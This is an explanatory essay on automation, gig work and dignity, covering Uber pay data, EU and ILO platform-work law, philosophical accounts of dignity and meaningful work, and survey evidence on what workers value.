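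*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what had changed for Uber drivers, using records that 258 drivers obtained from the company under data protection law. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, helped them obtain the records, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

In the year after the change, drivers' average hourly pay fell 14 percent after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06, counting all the time they were logged in and available. Counting only the time they spent driving to or carrying passengers, as Uber prefers, pay fell 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

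Uber says its average share of fares has remained stable, and in the records the mean did stay at 25 percent. But the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, while on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Of 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

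The researchers also tested whether pay had become less predictable. They trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from its distance, duration, time of day and dozens of other details. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. Models trained on one year's trips scored 0.84 for 2022 but far below 0 for 2023, when the new system arrived. For 2024 the score rose back to 0.89. Drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well had become almost useless, but the new system followed patterns that someone with enough data could learn. A single driver has much less data than the researchers had, and Uber can change the system again at any time.

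The drivers volunteered through a campaign group, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting times. For example, many new drivers may have joined at the same time, which would make waits longer under any pricing system. Uber disputes the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The evidence that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is much stronger than the evidence that the algorithm lowered pay.

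### What the law changes

Drivers for the same app can have more or less security depending on how the law classifies them. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, and that their working time included waiting for requests. According to Binns and colleagues, Uber has complied only in part and still doesn't pay drivers for the time they spend waiting.

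The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to deal with similar disputes. When a platform controls how people work, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves each country to define them, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them, and may not process data about workers' emotional state. Workers can contest important automated decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status* (2026).

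Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, on the Hungarian news site 444). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing protections in the process (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

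The delay matters because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country writes it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most live in countries that missed the deadline. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but it first sends them a formal letter and gives them about two months to answer.

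The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Government, employer and worker delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8. The treaty, Convention No. 193, covers pay, safety, social security, correct classification of workers and management by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). It applies to the self-employed as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026), so a platform could not escape it simply by calling its drivers contractors.

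But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and delegates failed to agree on a companion text on how to implement it. The United States voted against the convention, according to *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, an article by the employment law firm Littler. American drivers will therefore probably have to rely on state and city laws.

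## What dignity and meaningful work mean

The fourth premise of the argument is about dignity. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a US poll in which 67 percent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Respondents could have meant at least four things by "dignity", and losing a job affects each of those things differently.

### Four senses of dignity

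Inherent dignity is the worth that every person has, whatever they do or earn. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. A person has dignity and so cannot be replaced by an equivalent, as a thing with a price can. Kant counted skill and diligence at work among the things with a market price. On his view, a machine can take over a cashier's labour without affecting her dignity.

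Social standing, or recognition by others as an equal who contributes, is closer to the ancient meaning of dignity, which was a person's rank. Other people can withhold this recognition, so a man loses some of his standing if his neighbours start treating him as a scrounger after he loses his job.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described self-respect as a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out, together with confidence in her ability to carry them out. A government can't give people self-respect, but it can secure what Rawls called its social bases, such as equal rights. Money can also affect self-respect. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

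Dignity can also mean respectful treatment at work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reviews how robotics researchers think about unpleasant jobs. It includes in this kind of dignity how much control workers have over their work, how they get on with colleagues and how well managers supervise them.

| Sense of dignity | What losing a job can do | What a degrading job can do |
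|---|---|---|
| Inherent dignity | Nothing | Nothing, though the employer fails to respect it |
| Social standing | Lower it, if others look down on people without jobs | Lower it, if others look down on the job |
| Self-respect | Lower it, especially if the worker blames herself | Lower it, if she comes to share her manager's opinion of her |
| Respectful treatment | End bad treatment as well as good | Deny it every day |

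If dignity means inherent dignity, the fourth premise is false. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, says that this dignity "can never be annulled" and that even an unconscious person has all of it. But it also accepts that people can live in undignified conditions, such as extreme poverty. Calling their lives undignified is then a criticism of the conditions, which contradict the worth these people still have.

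Most people seem to believe both that all human beings have dignity and that someone can fail to live a dignified life, as Jütten (2017) points out in *Dignity, Esteem, and Social Contribution*. Supporters of a basic income can use this to repair their premise by arguing that nobody should have to live in poverty and constant insecurity, precisely because everybody has dignity. On this view, people are entitled to an income because they already have dignity, so the income would not need to restore it.

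### Four goods of work

Meaningful work offers goods other than money. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, identify four: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They support the list with psychological and sociological research on why people work, and use examples to show that each good can exist without the others.

| Good | What it involves | Someone who has it but lacks others | Someone who lacks it but has others |
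|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence | Developing skills and achieving something with them | The young Karl Marx, wrestling with hard ideas, lonely and unrecognised | A worker whose job doesn't suit her talents |
| Social contribution | Doing something useful for society | A lonely gravedigger | A banker before the 2008 crash whose work was useless or harmful |
| Community | Working with others as relative equals | Workers who make cheap decorations together | The head of a very hierarchical organisation |
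| Social recognition | Earning other people's regard | A comedian who tells sexist jokes he doesn't find very funny | Brokers who invent a fairer kind of insurance but share their industry's bad name |

A low-paid job can therefore be rich in some of these goods. Refuse collection requires no formal qualification, but residents soon notice when it stops. But Gheaus and Herzog think the worst-paid jobs often provide none of the four. We need evidence from service workers to judge whether that is true of their jobs.

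Gheaus and Herzog consider the goods of work a matter of justice because people widely want them and can't buy them. People can in principle find these goods outside a job, by singing in a choir or running a youth club, but someone who works full time and looks after children has little time for either. If her job offers none of the goods and takes up the time she could use to find them elsewhere, a higher wage doesn't make up for the loss.

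On this account, a basic income would make it less important for jobs to provide these goods, because people could afford to leave paid work and look for them elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog think the difficulty of sharing out good jobs fairly could be a reason to support a basic income, though they do not commit to one. The payment would have to be large enough to live on, since a cashier who received $500 a month would still need to work most of her hours.

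### Whether meaning is in the experience or in the work

Philosophers disagree about what makes work meaningful. Subjectivists think a job is meaningful if the worker finds it meaningful. Objectivists think it depends on the work itself, for example on whether it takes skill or benefits anyone.

The American philosopher Richard Taylor illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it always rolls back down. Taylor imagined that the gods also give Sisyphus a strong desire to push boulders. He now loves what he does, so a strict subjectivist has to call it meaningful, although it achieves as little as before. An employer could exploit this view by giving workers a sense of purpose instead of a better job. Gheaus and Herzog take titles such as "building engineer" for a janitor as a sign that workers want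 status, but a new title doesn't change the work.

Pure objectivism has the opposite problem. If a care aide finds her skilled, useful work deadening, it would be odd to tell her that it is meaningful. The philosopher Susan Wolf therefore requires both elements, because she thinks people find meaning when they love something worth loving. *Good Work*, an article on the value of contributing to society, similarly argues that doing good for others can make work a real good in a person's life, provided she cares about doing it. A mixed view accounts for both Sisyphus and the care aide, although people will still disagree about which work is worthwhile.

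The dispute over what makes work meaningful affects how to read surveys. Chan and colleagues describe one kind of wellbeing as the extent to which people realise their potential, but the usual measures ask people about their own sense of purpose and growth. A survey can therefore show that cashiers find their work meaningful, but it can't show that subjectivists are right that this is enough to make it meaningful.

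### The argument that dignity needs paid work

The claim that nobody can live with dignity without a paid job rests on three premises:

1. To live with dignity, a person needs others to recognise her as a full member of society.
2. Others recognise her as a full member because she contributes.
3. She contributes through paid work.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth offers one of the best defences of the first premise. Jacobin's *A Truly Free Society Demands Workplace Democracy* (2025), a review of one of his books, explains that Honneth follows G. W. F. Hegel in thinking that modern societies must offer their members several kinds of social recognition. Hegel wrote in 1821 that a man "is somebody" through his competence and regular income, and finds his honour in his occupation. People struggle to keep believing in their own abilities if nobody else seems to, so a lack of recognition can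 damage their self-respect as well as their standing.

However, inherent dignity needs no recognition, so the premise can apply only to the other senses of dignity. Some recognition also doesn't depend on work. Unemployed people have the same right to a fair trial as employed people, and their votes count equally. But they may lose esteem, the regard people earn through what they do. The premise is plausible if living with dignity includes having some esteem, but dignity then depends on other people's opinions, which may be unfair.

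The second premise is central to the work of the American philosopher Michael Sandel, who calls for "contributive justice". Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes this as positive recognition of a person's contribution and role in society. Sandel thinks much of the anger behind populism comes from working people who see money and prestige go to those who manage money rather than those who produce valuable goods. If he is right, a monthly payment alone would not remove the grievance, because it would let people buy more without showing them that anyone values what they do.

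In *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 encyclical (a formal papal letter) on human work, Pope John Paul II taught that work expresses and increases a person's dignity, so that through work people become in a sense "more a human being". He called unemployment an evil in all cases. He also hoped that workers would "be more" as well as have more, which a basic income could not achieve by itself.

But John Paul II thought that work of any kind has dignity because a person does it, and he did not think that people get their worth from having a job. He also derived a duty to support unemployed people from their right to life and subsistence, which does not depend on their working. His teaching therefore supports both creating jobs and paying people who have none.

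Leo XIV (2026) returns to the dignity of work in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He discusses the value of work and the problem of unemployment, and rejects the idea that a full life means "having more". Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary with the same title, calls his teaching on work true and necessary but complains that its categories date from 1891 and 1981. The complaint has some force, because principles of fair pay and decent conditions matter while people have jobs but offer less guidance if machines leave many people without one.

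The hardest cases for the second premise are people who can't contribute, such as those with advanced dementia. Most of us think they are full members of society and that treating them as anything less would be wrong. Supporters of the premise could limit it to people who can contribute, but full membership would then rest on something other than contribution.

Harcourt (2024), in *On Axel Honneth and the Democratization of Work*, raises a more radical doubt by asking whether philosophers praised labour partly to persuade people to be willing and obedient workers. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who denied that labour is the essence of human life and thought that life consisted just as much of pleasure, rest and festivity. Even if philosophers had this motive, it would not make their belief about labour false, and a woman who has learned to value herself through her job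 still suffers when she loses it. The history does suggest, though, that a society could learn to esteem people for other things.

The third premise is the weakest, because unpaid care is also a contribution. Suppose two women each look after their own elderly father, unpaid, for 30 hours a week. They then swap fathers and pay each other $17.21 an hour, the median wage for home health and personal care aides. Each earns about $516 a week and pays the other the same amount. Both women now have jobs, but the fathers receive the same amount of care and, taxes aside, neither woman is richer. If dignity required paid work, the women would have gained it from the swap.

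Honneth and John Paul II both reject the third premise. *The Working Sovereign* (Honneth, 2024) defines labour as any regular task that helps maintain what a society generally wants to keep in its way of life. An earlier essay, *Labour* (Honneth, 2022), counts cooking and childcare at home, because the community values their results and has standards for doing them well, but excludes fishing or playing music with friends purely for enjoyment. John Paul II includes any human activity that we can recognise as work. He proposed grants for mothers who care for their children full time, which would give them an income without a job, though he assumed that this role belonged to women.

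A defender of paid work can reply that a wage is evidence of being valued that family life can't provide. A father may praise his daughter's care because he loves her, whereas strangers pay only for what they want. This helps explain why losing a job can hurt so much, but pay is a poor measure of contribution. Herzog, in *How can we strengthen the contributory logic of work?*, notes that the pandemic drew attention to the difference between pay and contribution, when the public recognised how much it depended on nurses and others in "systemically relevant jobs". Sandel, in his complaint about financiers, also assumes that the market often rewards the wrong people. If so, a cleaner's low wage or a carer's lack of one doesn't show that they contribute little or nothing.

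Society has often been slow to recognise workers' contributions. Honneth describes how a series of thinkers from John Locke to Marx modelled labour on making things, and so overlooked people who cooked, cleaned, delivered and cared. Shortly after 1900, domestic service was the largest employment category in England, yet social thinkers almost entirely ignored it. Those servants had paid jobs but received little esteem for them.

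Honneth also sets a standard that many jobs fail to meet. In *Trabalho e reconhecimento*, Honneth (2008) argues that fair work must pay enough for a decent life and be organised so that workers can understand their tasks as a contribution to the community. A cleaning job that pays poverty wages fails the first test, however useful the work is. Honneth nonetheless rejects a basic income. *The sovereign worker*, a Spanish discussion of his book, disputes this position. His broad definition of labour makes it harder to defend, since a basic income would support people who do the unpaid labour he wants society to recognise.

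The argument therefore shows only that losing a job can damage a person's standing and self-respect where people give esteem mainly for paid work. Remedies include creating jobs and giving more esteem to unpaid work.

### A worker who learns that a machine could replace her

Suppose a woman has answered the phone at a heating-repair company for 15 years. She calms worried customers, works out which faults are urgent and sends the right engineer. The owner tests software that does all this as well as she does for a tenth of her wage. He keeps her on at full pay because he is fond of her and doubts that she would find another job, but she then finds out about the test.

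Her working day has not changed, but she may well feel that it has lost its point. A strict subjectivist would have to say that the discovery itself destroyed the meaning of her work, and that the owner could have preserved that meaning by hiding the results better. Many people in her place would still want to know, which suggests that they care about being useful as well as feeling useful.

The receptionist keeps some of the goods of work. She is as skilled as ever, just as chess players can still excel although computers beat them, and she still has her colleagues. It is harder to judge whether she still contributes. She does help customers with broken boilers, and people normally deserve credit for useful work that someone else could have done. A surgeon who saves a patient has contributed even if another surgeon was free to operate. But the surgeon has at least spared a colleague an operation,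 whereas the receptionist spares nobody any work by taking a call that software could have handled.

She also costs the company more than the software would. If she earns the median for customer service representatives, about $45,000 a year, the software would cost $4,500, so roughly $40,000 of her wage is now a gift. The owner still values her as someone he cares about, but that is different from the esteem she thought she had earned. Her inherent dignity is unaffected, and her self-respect may suffer in only one of the two parts Rawls describes: she may doubt that her work is worth doing while remaining confident in her abilities.

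Gheaus and Herzog's examples suggest that the job could still be worth having for the skill and the company. *Good Work* gives reason to doubt this, arguing that most people want work, and the chance to realise themselves through it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. For such people, skill and company may lose much of their appeal once the work no longer seems to help anyone. The philosopher Jon Elster had a similar worry about guaranteed jobs.

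An owner could find out what a worker values by offering her the same pay whether or not she comes in. If she stays at home, the wage was probably what she needed most. If she keeps coming in to see her colleagues, she values community even when she isn't contributing. If she takes the money and volunteers for a crisis helpline that is short of people, she wanted to be useful and no longer needed this job to do it.

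If some customers in the story would rather talk to a person, she gives them something the software cannot, and less of her wage is a gift. Her job is precarious even at full pay because it depends on the owner's goodwill, and the owner could sell the company to someone less kind. A basic income large enough to live on would end that dependence, but she would still have to find someone who needed her help.

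## Whether low-paid service jobs can give dignity

Most low-paid service workers, unlike the receptionist, do work that somebody still needs them to do. The fourth premise is that even these jobs cannot sustain dignity. No job can take away inherent dignity, so the premise must be about social standing, self-respect or how others treat people at work.

### Gorz's servant class

In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989), the French philosopher André Gorz feared that automation would create a new class of servants. Machines save working time, but people with secure, well-paid jobs keep their long hours and high incomes while others lose their place in the economy. The first group then pays the second to clean, run errands and deliver meals, which almost anyone can do for themselves.

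Gorz contrasted house cleaning with services that save time for society as a whole. A laundry with large machines might need one hour of labour for washing that would take its customers ten hours at home. A house cleaner spends about two hours to save her client two hours, so the client gains only because he can "purchase time more cheaply" than he can sell his own.

If a client earns $100 an hour and his cleaner earns $17.71, the US median for janitors and cleaners, two hours of cleaning cost him $35.42. He earns that in about 21 minutes, so he saves an hour and 39 minutes. If the cleaner hired someone for two hours at her own wage, she would have to work two hours to pay for it and would save no time. The trade makes sense only when the client earns much more per hour than the cleaner.

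Gorz also objected that clients pay partly for the pleasure of being served, so the worker has to please as well as clean. He argued that the work keeps her from developing other skills, and that people then take her humble position as a sign of inferiority. In British censuses between 1851 and 1911, servants made up 14 percent of the working population. Gorz thought that modern service companies made the relationship between servant and client less visible but did not end it.

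Gorz's argument covers fewer jobs than it first seems to. He had no objection to cleaning or catering that relies on skills or equipment customers lack, and his criticism would not apply to a professional who cleans in one hour what takes her client two. Nor does it cover warehouse staff and shelf stockers, who don't serve anyone personally. He even thought that a housewife who took a job in a school canteen gained standing, because she now had a public role, fixed duties and the right to go home when she had finished. Canteen work rarely pays well, so he did not consider a job servile just because it paid little.

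Cleaners also might not be better off if households stopped hiring them. If their pay rose close to their clients' pay, many households would do their own cleaning. Gorz would have welcomed that, but cleaners who couldn't find other work might be worse off.

### Care and other necessary work

Care is expected to provide more new low-paid jobs in the United States than any other kind of work, and Gorz did not count it as servants' work. An aide who washes a man who cannot wash himself is meeting a need, not selling him free time. Gorz pointed out that the number of disabled people's homes a helper cleans does not measure how well she helps them. People also still feel indebted to a good carer after paying her, because she has taken an interest in them as human beings. The same task, such as mopping a floor, can therefore be servants' work when done for a healthy executive and care when done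 for someone who can't bend down.

Gorz also believed that money should not be a carer's main motive, and he hoped volunteers would eventually do much of the care work. That ideal is risky for paid carers, because an employer can praise an aide's vocation instead of raising her pay, and her devotion to her clients makes it harder to leave.

In *Sharing Burdensome Work*, Kandiyali distinguishes several things that can be wrong with a necessary job. The main example is Sabrina Hopps, who cleaned patients' rooms in a Washington hospital facility during the pandemic. She valued providing a vital service, but said housekeeping "has never been respected".

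| Problem | In Hopps's job | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | $14.60 an hour, too little to support her family | A higher wage |
| Burdens of the task | Dirty, repetitive and exhausting work, with a risk of infection | Sharing the work, better equipment or automation |
| Lack of appreciation | People think of doctors and nurses and forget the cleaners | Recognising how necessary and how hard the work is |
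| Low status | Others don't treat cleaners as equals | Treating them as equals whatever they contribute |

Only the burdens are part of the task itself. A hospital could double Hopps's pay, and her colleagues could start treating her as an equal, without any change in how she cleans a room.

Kandiyali thinks it is unjust for these burdens to fall on only some people when society could avoid this, and proposes that all citizens do some of the work. This would spread the burdens and show everyone how hard the work is. But Kandiyali accepts that so many extra workers would probably push down wages and leave some cleaners without jobs, which is the crowding problem again. The plan would therefore need living wages and generous unconditional payments to people out of work.

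The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), rejected full sharing of dirty work because it would require extraordinary state control. He preferred partial, symbolic sharing, to break the link between dirty work and low respect. If surgeons cleaned wards for one day a month, Hopps would still do most of the cleaning, but the surgeons might find it harder to look down on her. Walzer also described a San Francisco refuse company that its workers owned. The work was still dirty, but ownership gave the collectors a say in running the company and a share of its earnings.

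Knoll argues in *The Cardinal Role of Respect and Self-Respect* that respect is a central aim of Walzer's theory. Walzer distinguished self-respect from self-esteem. A refuse collector may know that others rank his job low and still respect himself for doing it properly.

Studies of refuse collectors suggest that stigma doesn't always destroy self-respect. Nakajima and colleagues report that Americans give the job a prestige score of about 34 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for personal care aides. Sanitation workers in New York feel invisible to the people they serve. Many still take great pride in their work and enjoy their colleagues' company, though their pride doesn't excuse the people who look down on them. Other waste workers suffer from low self-esteem.

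### What people want from their jobs

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tested how much people care about things other than pay. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works.

Jacobs sorted workers by whether they rated pay and benefits, purpose and learning, companionship at work, or status as most important. About 33 percent put purpose and learning first, 26 percent pay and benefits, 23 percent companionship and 17 percent status. These shares hardly varied with income. Purpose and learning came first for 32 percent of people in the poorest third of households and 34 percent in the richest third. Occupations differed slightly more, with 31 percent of service and sales workers and 38 percent of professionals putting purpose and learning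 first.

The results somewhat overstate non-monetary motives. About a third of the workers Jacobs classified gave their top rating to two or three of the four categories. Jacobs put them in whichever of those categories the fewest people rated that highly, so many who cared equally about pay and purpose counted as motivated by purpose. More fundamentally, the ratings measure what people consider important, which their jobs may not provide; a cashier can care deeply about purpose because her job has none. The survey is good evidence that poorer people want as much from work as richer people do, but weaker evidence that their jobs provide it.

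Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The offers started at 60 percent of their current pay and rose in steps of 10 points to 120 percent, with benefits such as pensions preserved. In Jacobs's model, the lowest acceptable offer is

T = M + (N₁ − N₀) / α

where M is the worker's pay, N₁ is the non-monetary value of having the job, N₀ is the non-monetary value of life without it, and α is how much she values an extra dollar. If she would lose more than she gained by leaving, apart from the money, she asks for more than her pay.

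A slight majority would quit in exchange for 80 percent of their pay or less, and about 75 percent would quit for full pay. Take a cashier who earns $32,880 a year and would leave for 80 percent of it, or $26,304. Apart from the wage, not having the job is worth $6,576 a year more to her than having it. She may still find some purpose in her work, but not enough to outweigh its burdens and the free time she gives up.

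Another 20 percent refused even 120 percent of their pay. Low-income workers refused about as often (21 percent) as high-income ones (22 percent). But the Indian sample raised the overall refusal rate. Jacobs recruited that sample online, and it consisted mostly of graduates in white-collar jobs. In the other three countries, between 16 and 18 percent refused.

Nobody in the survey had to give up a job or a wage, so people may have exaggerated their attachment to work. Some may have doubted that the income would last. Others may have expected a raise, though Jacobs found that workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, would quit for less than older workers. Unlike the offer in the survey, a basic income would not require people to quit, so the answers can't be used to predict how many would stop working if they received one.

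Refusing to quit does not prove that a job gives someone dignity. A worker might stay because she loves what she does or because she dreads what her neighbours would think of her without a job.

### Respect from managers and colleagues

In *Dignity at Work* (2001), the sociologist Randy Hodson compared ethnographies, studies in which researchers spend long periods observing or working alongside people. He treated dignity as something workers defend, for example by taking pride in good work or resisting abusive managers. Equitable Growth's *Why workplace dignity is valuable to U.S. workers* identifies three themes in the studies he reviewed: autonomy, supervision and relationships with co-workers. All three depend heavily on how an employer organises the work. But ethnographers choose which workplaces to study, so their accounts cannot show how common good or bad treatment is.

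*Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market* (Dube, Naidu and Reich, 2022) estimated how much workers at Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, value respectful treatment. The researchers recruited workers through Facebook adverts and collected 10,211 surveys between November 2019 and April 2020. Respondents considered imaginary job offers with randomly varied pay and conditions, and said whether they would leave Walmart for them. If better treatment at the new job makes workers as likely to leave as a 10 percent raise does, it is worth 10 percent of their wage to them.

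The researchers measured dignity by asking whether workers could express themselves and rely on their colleagues, and whether their supervisor treated them with respect and treated everyone fairly. Moving from the worst to the best score on all four was worth the same to workers as a 20 percent raise, or $2.71 an hour at the average wage of $13.54. A more ordinary difference in treatment (one standard deviation) was worth a raise of 6 to 8 percent.

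The workers most wanted more paid hours. A fair supervisor also mattered more to them than a less physically demanding job, on which they did not place a significant value.

Differences between stores also accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how much workers valued the treatment they reported. Jobs are similar across Walmart stores, so this suggests that local managers and colleagues affect how workers are treated, although chance would produce some of the variation in stores with only a few respondents.

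Dube and colleagues tested whether employers treat workers worse when they have to pay them more, using Walmart's company-wide minimum wage of $11 an hour, which raised pay most in low-wage states. They found no sign that managers in those states became less respectful or that other conditions got worse. They also found that workers valued a respectful supervisor more when the wage on offer was higher, so respect was not a substitute for decent pay.

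The sample was 73 percent female, compared with 54 percent of Walmart's workforce. The choices were also hypothetical. As a partial check, the researchers offered a link to real vacancies at the wage in question to people who said they would leave. Few clicked, but more did when the wage was higher. The dollar values may also understate how much dignity matters, because someone who can barely pay her rent cannot afford to give up much pay for a kinder manager.

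### Whether a bad job is worse than none

If the worst jobs harm people more than unemployment does, pushing everyone into work is a poor way to protect their dignity. In *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health* (2011), Peter Butterworth and colleagues followed about 7,000 working-age Australians through seven annual surveys. They scored jobs on how demanding and secure they were, how much control workers had, and whether workers thought their pay was fair.

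Unemployed people had worse mental health than employed people on average, but no worse than people in the poorest-quality jobs. What happened to unemployed people depended on the job they found:

| What unemployed people did next | Average change in mental health (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Moved into a high-quality job | +3.3 |
| Stayed unemployed | −1.0 |
| Moved into a poor-quality job | −5.6 |

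In *Re-employment, job quality, health and allostatic load biomarkers* (2018), Tarani Chandola and Nan Zhang studied 1,116 British adults aged 35 to 75 who were unemployed in 2009 or 2010. Those who moved into poor-quality jobs went on to have higher levels of chronic stress, measured by physical indicators such as cholesterol and inflammation, than those who stayed unemployed, and their mental health was no better.

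Neither study could assign people to jobs at random. Chandola and Zhang found that healthier people were more likely to get good jobs, so some of the apparent health benefit of good jobs was due to who was hired. People who accept bad jobs may also be under more financial pressure than those who keep looking, which could harm their health whatever job they took.

These results are evidence against the idea that any job is better than none, although poor health is not the same as a lack of dignity. They don't show that low-paid work is bad in general, because both studies rated jobs on several features besides pay. By these measures, a secure job on a modest wage could score better than an insecure one that paid more.

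### How AI changes the meaning of a job

Evidence on how AI affects the meaning of low-paid jobs is limited. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024, including eight who worked in restaurants and bars. Five of the eight found their jobs meaningful, mainly because they met people or took pride in their craft, and three found them routine. When they imagined working with AI, five still expected meaningful work and three still expected to be bored. Five also expected to talk less with colleagues, because there would be fewer of them.

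Some service workers thought that working with AI would raise their social standing, but IT and healthcare workers feared that the public would assume AI did most of their work. These are guesses by a very small group. Only two of the service workers had tried ChatGPT, and each person imagined a different AI system.

Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier call-centre study, in which an organisation automated its simple customer-service tasks. Emotional support then made up more of the employees' work, and they found it more meaningful. But the simple tasks had given them a chance to rest, and the job became more draining without them.

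AI may also take over the parts of office work that people like most. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. The study then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so most of those ratings did not come from workers. It mainly covered computer work. If employers automate the exposed tasks, office workers who keep their jobs could find them less satisfying.

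Automation can remove a job's burdens and its pleasures together, as in refuse collection. US refuse collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate. The US workplace safety institute recommends trucks with a mechanical arm, which spare collectors the lifting. But Nakajima and colleagues point out that such a truck needs only a driver, who stays in the cab and works the arm with a joystick. The job becomes safer but lonelier and less varied, and cameras may leave the driver feeling watched. A city could restore some variety by rotating drivers between tasks, but it could not easily give them back a crew, because much of the saving comes from employing one person instead of two.

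## Whether people can have dignity without paid work

When a city replaces a two-person refuse crew with one driver and a mechanical arm, the other collector needs a new job. The fourth premise implies that he cannot live with dignity if he never finds one. Some philosophers think instead that people with enough money could live better without jobs.

### Danaher's case for a life without jobs

The philosopher John Danaher, in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), welcomes the automation of work, which he defines as anything people do for an economic reward. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs but objects to the system as a whole. He argues that it usually makes sense for each person to take a job, but when everyone does, the resulting labour market gives employers too much power, spreads insecurity and takes over people's time and thoughts. He thinks technology is making these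 problems worse. He also thinks people would use their freedom well if they no longer had to earn a living, provided a basic income or something similar kept them from destitution.

He recognises, however, that machines capable enough to end paid work could also take over unpaid activities that give people a purpose, such as research and charity. A former cashier might offer to help at a food bank and find that it didn't need her.

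Danaher's solution is a life centered on games, friends and family. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Many crafts would become games in this sense. Nobody would need a handmade table, but a carpenter could still spend years learning to make one well, without worrying about whether it would sell.

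Such a life could offer excellence and community, two of the four goods that Gheaus and Herzog find in work. It offers little social contribution, because Danaher defines games as activities that serve no larger purpose. He replies that insisting on contributing could be wrong if machines did the job better. If driverless cars were safer, a person who insisted on driving would be endangering others. He also argues that giving up work seems selfish only while other people have to work to support you. That is a good reply if machines do nearly everything, but today jobless people depend partly on other people's taxes. Danaher says that someone without a job now risks being seen as "a social pariah".

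### Whether people want jobs only because they lack alternatives

Most people say they want to work, which looks like a strong objection to Danaher. Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, argues that governments should give this desire less weight than others because it is an adaptive preference, meaning one that people form in response to unjust limits on their options. For example, women in a society that keeps them out of universities may come not to want higher education, but that would be a poor reason to keep excluding them.

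Cholbi thinks the desire for a job developed under unjust conditions, because many jobs pay too little, employers control too much of workers' lives, and almost everyone has to work to live decently. He thinks this injustice shaped the desire, partly because people find life without work almost unthinkable and want to work even though they dislike much about their jobs. In one American survey he cites, 51 percent of workers were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six features: hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income.

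This is weak evidence of a distorted desire. "Satisfied" is a lower standard than "very satisfied", and the six features leave out skill, purpose and company. A nurse can reasonably dislike her hours and pension and still want to be a nurse. The argument also applies to people without work. A man who says he never wanted a job, after looking for one for three years without success, resembles the fox more closely than a cashier who likes her job.

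Even if the desire for work is adaptive, satisfying it may be good for people. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that an adaptive preference can benefit the person who has it. Cholbi accepts that people would suffer if their jobs disappeared while they still wanted them. He therefore proposes a gradual change, with shorter working weeks, earlier retirement, less emphasis on careers in schools, and benefits that don't depend on looking for work.

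### Marienthal and the hidden benefits of work

In the winter of 1931–32, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. About three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment relief. The villagers had much more free time, but many did less. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who had lost her factory job and longed to go back. "It's not only for the money", she said.

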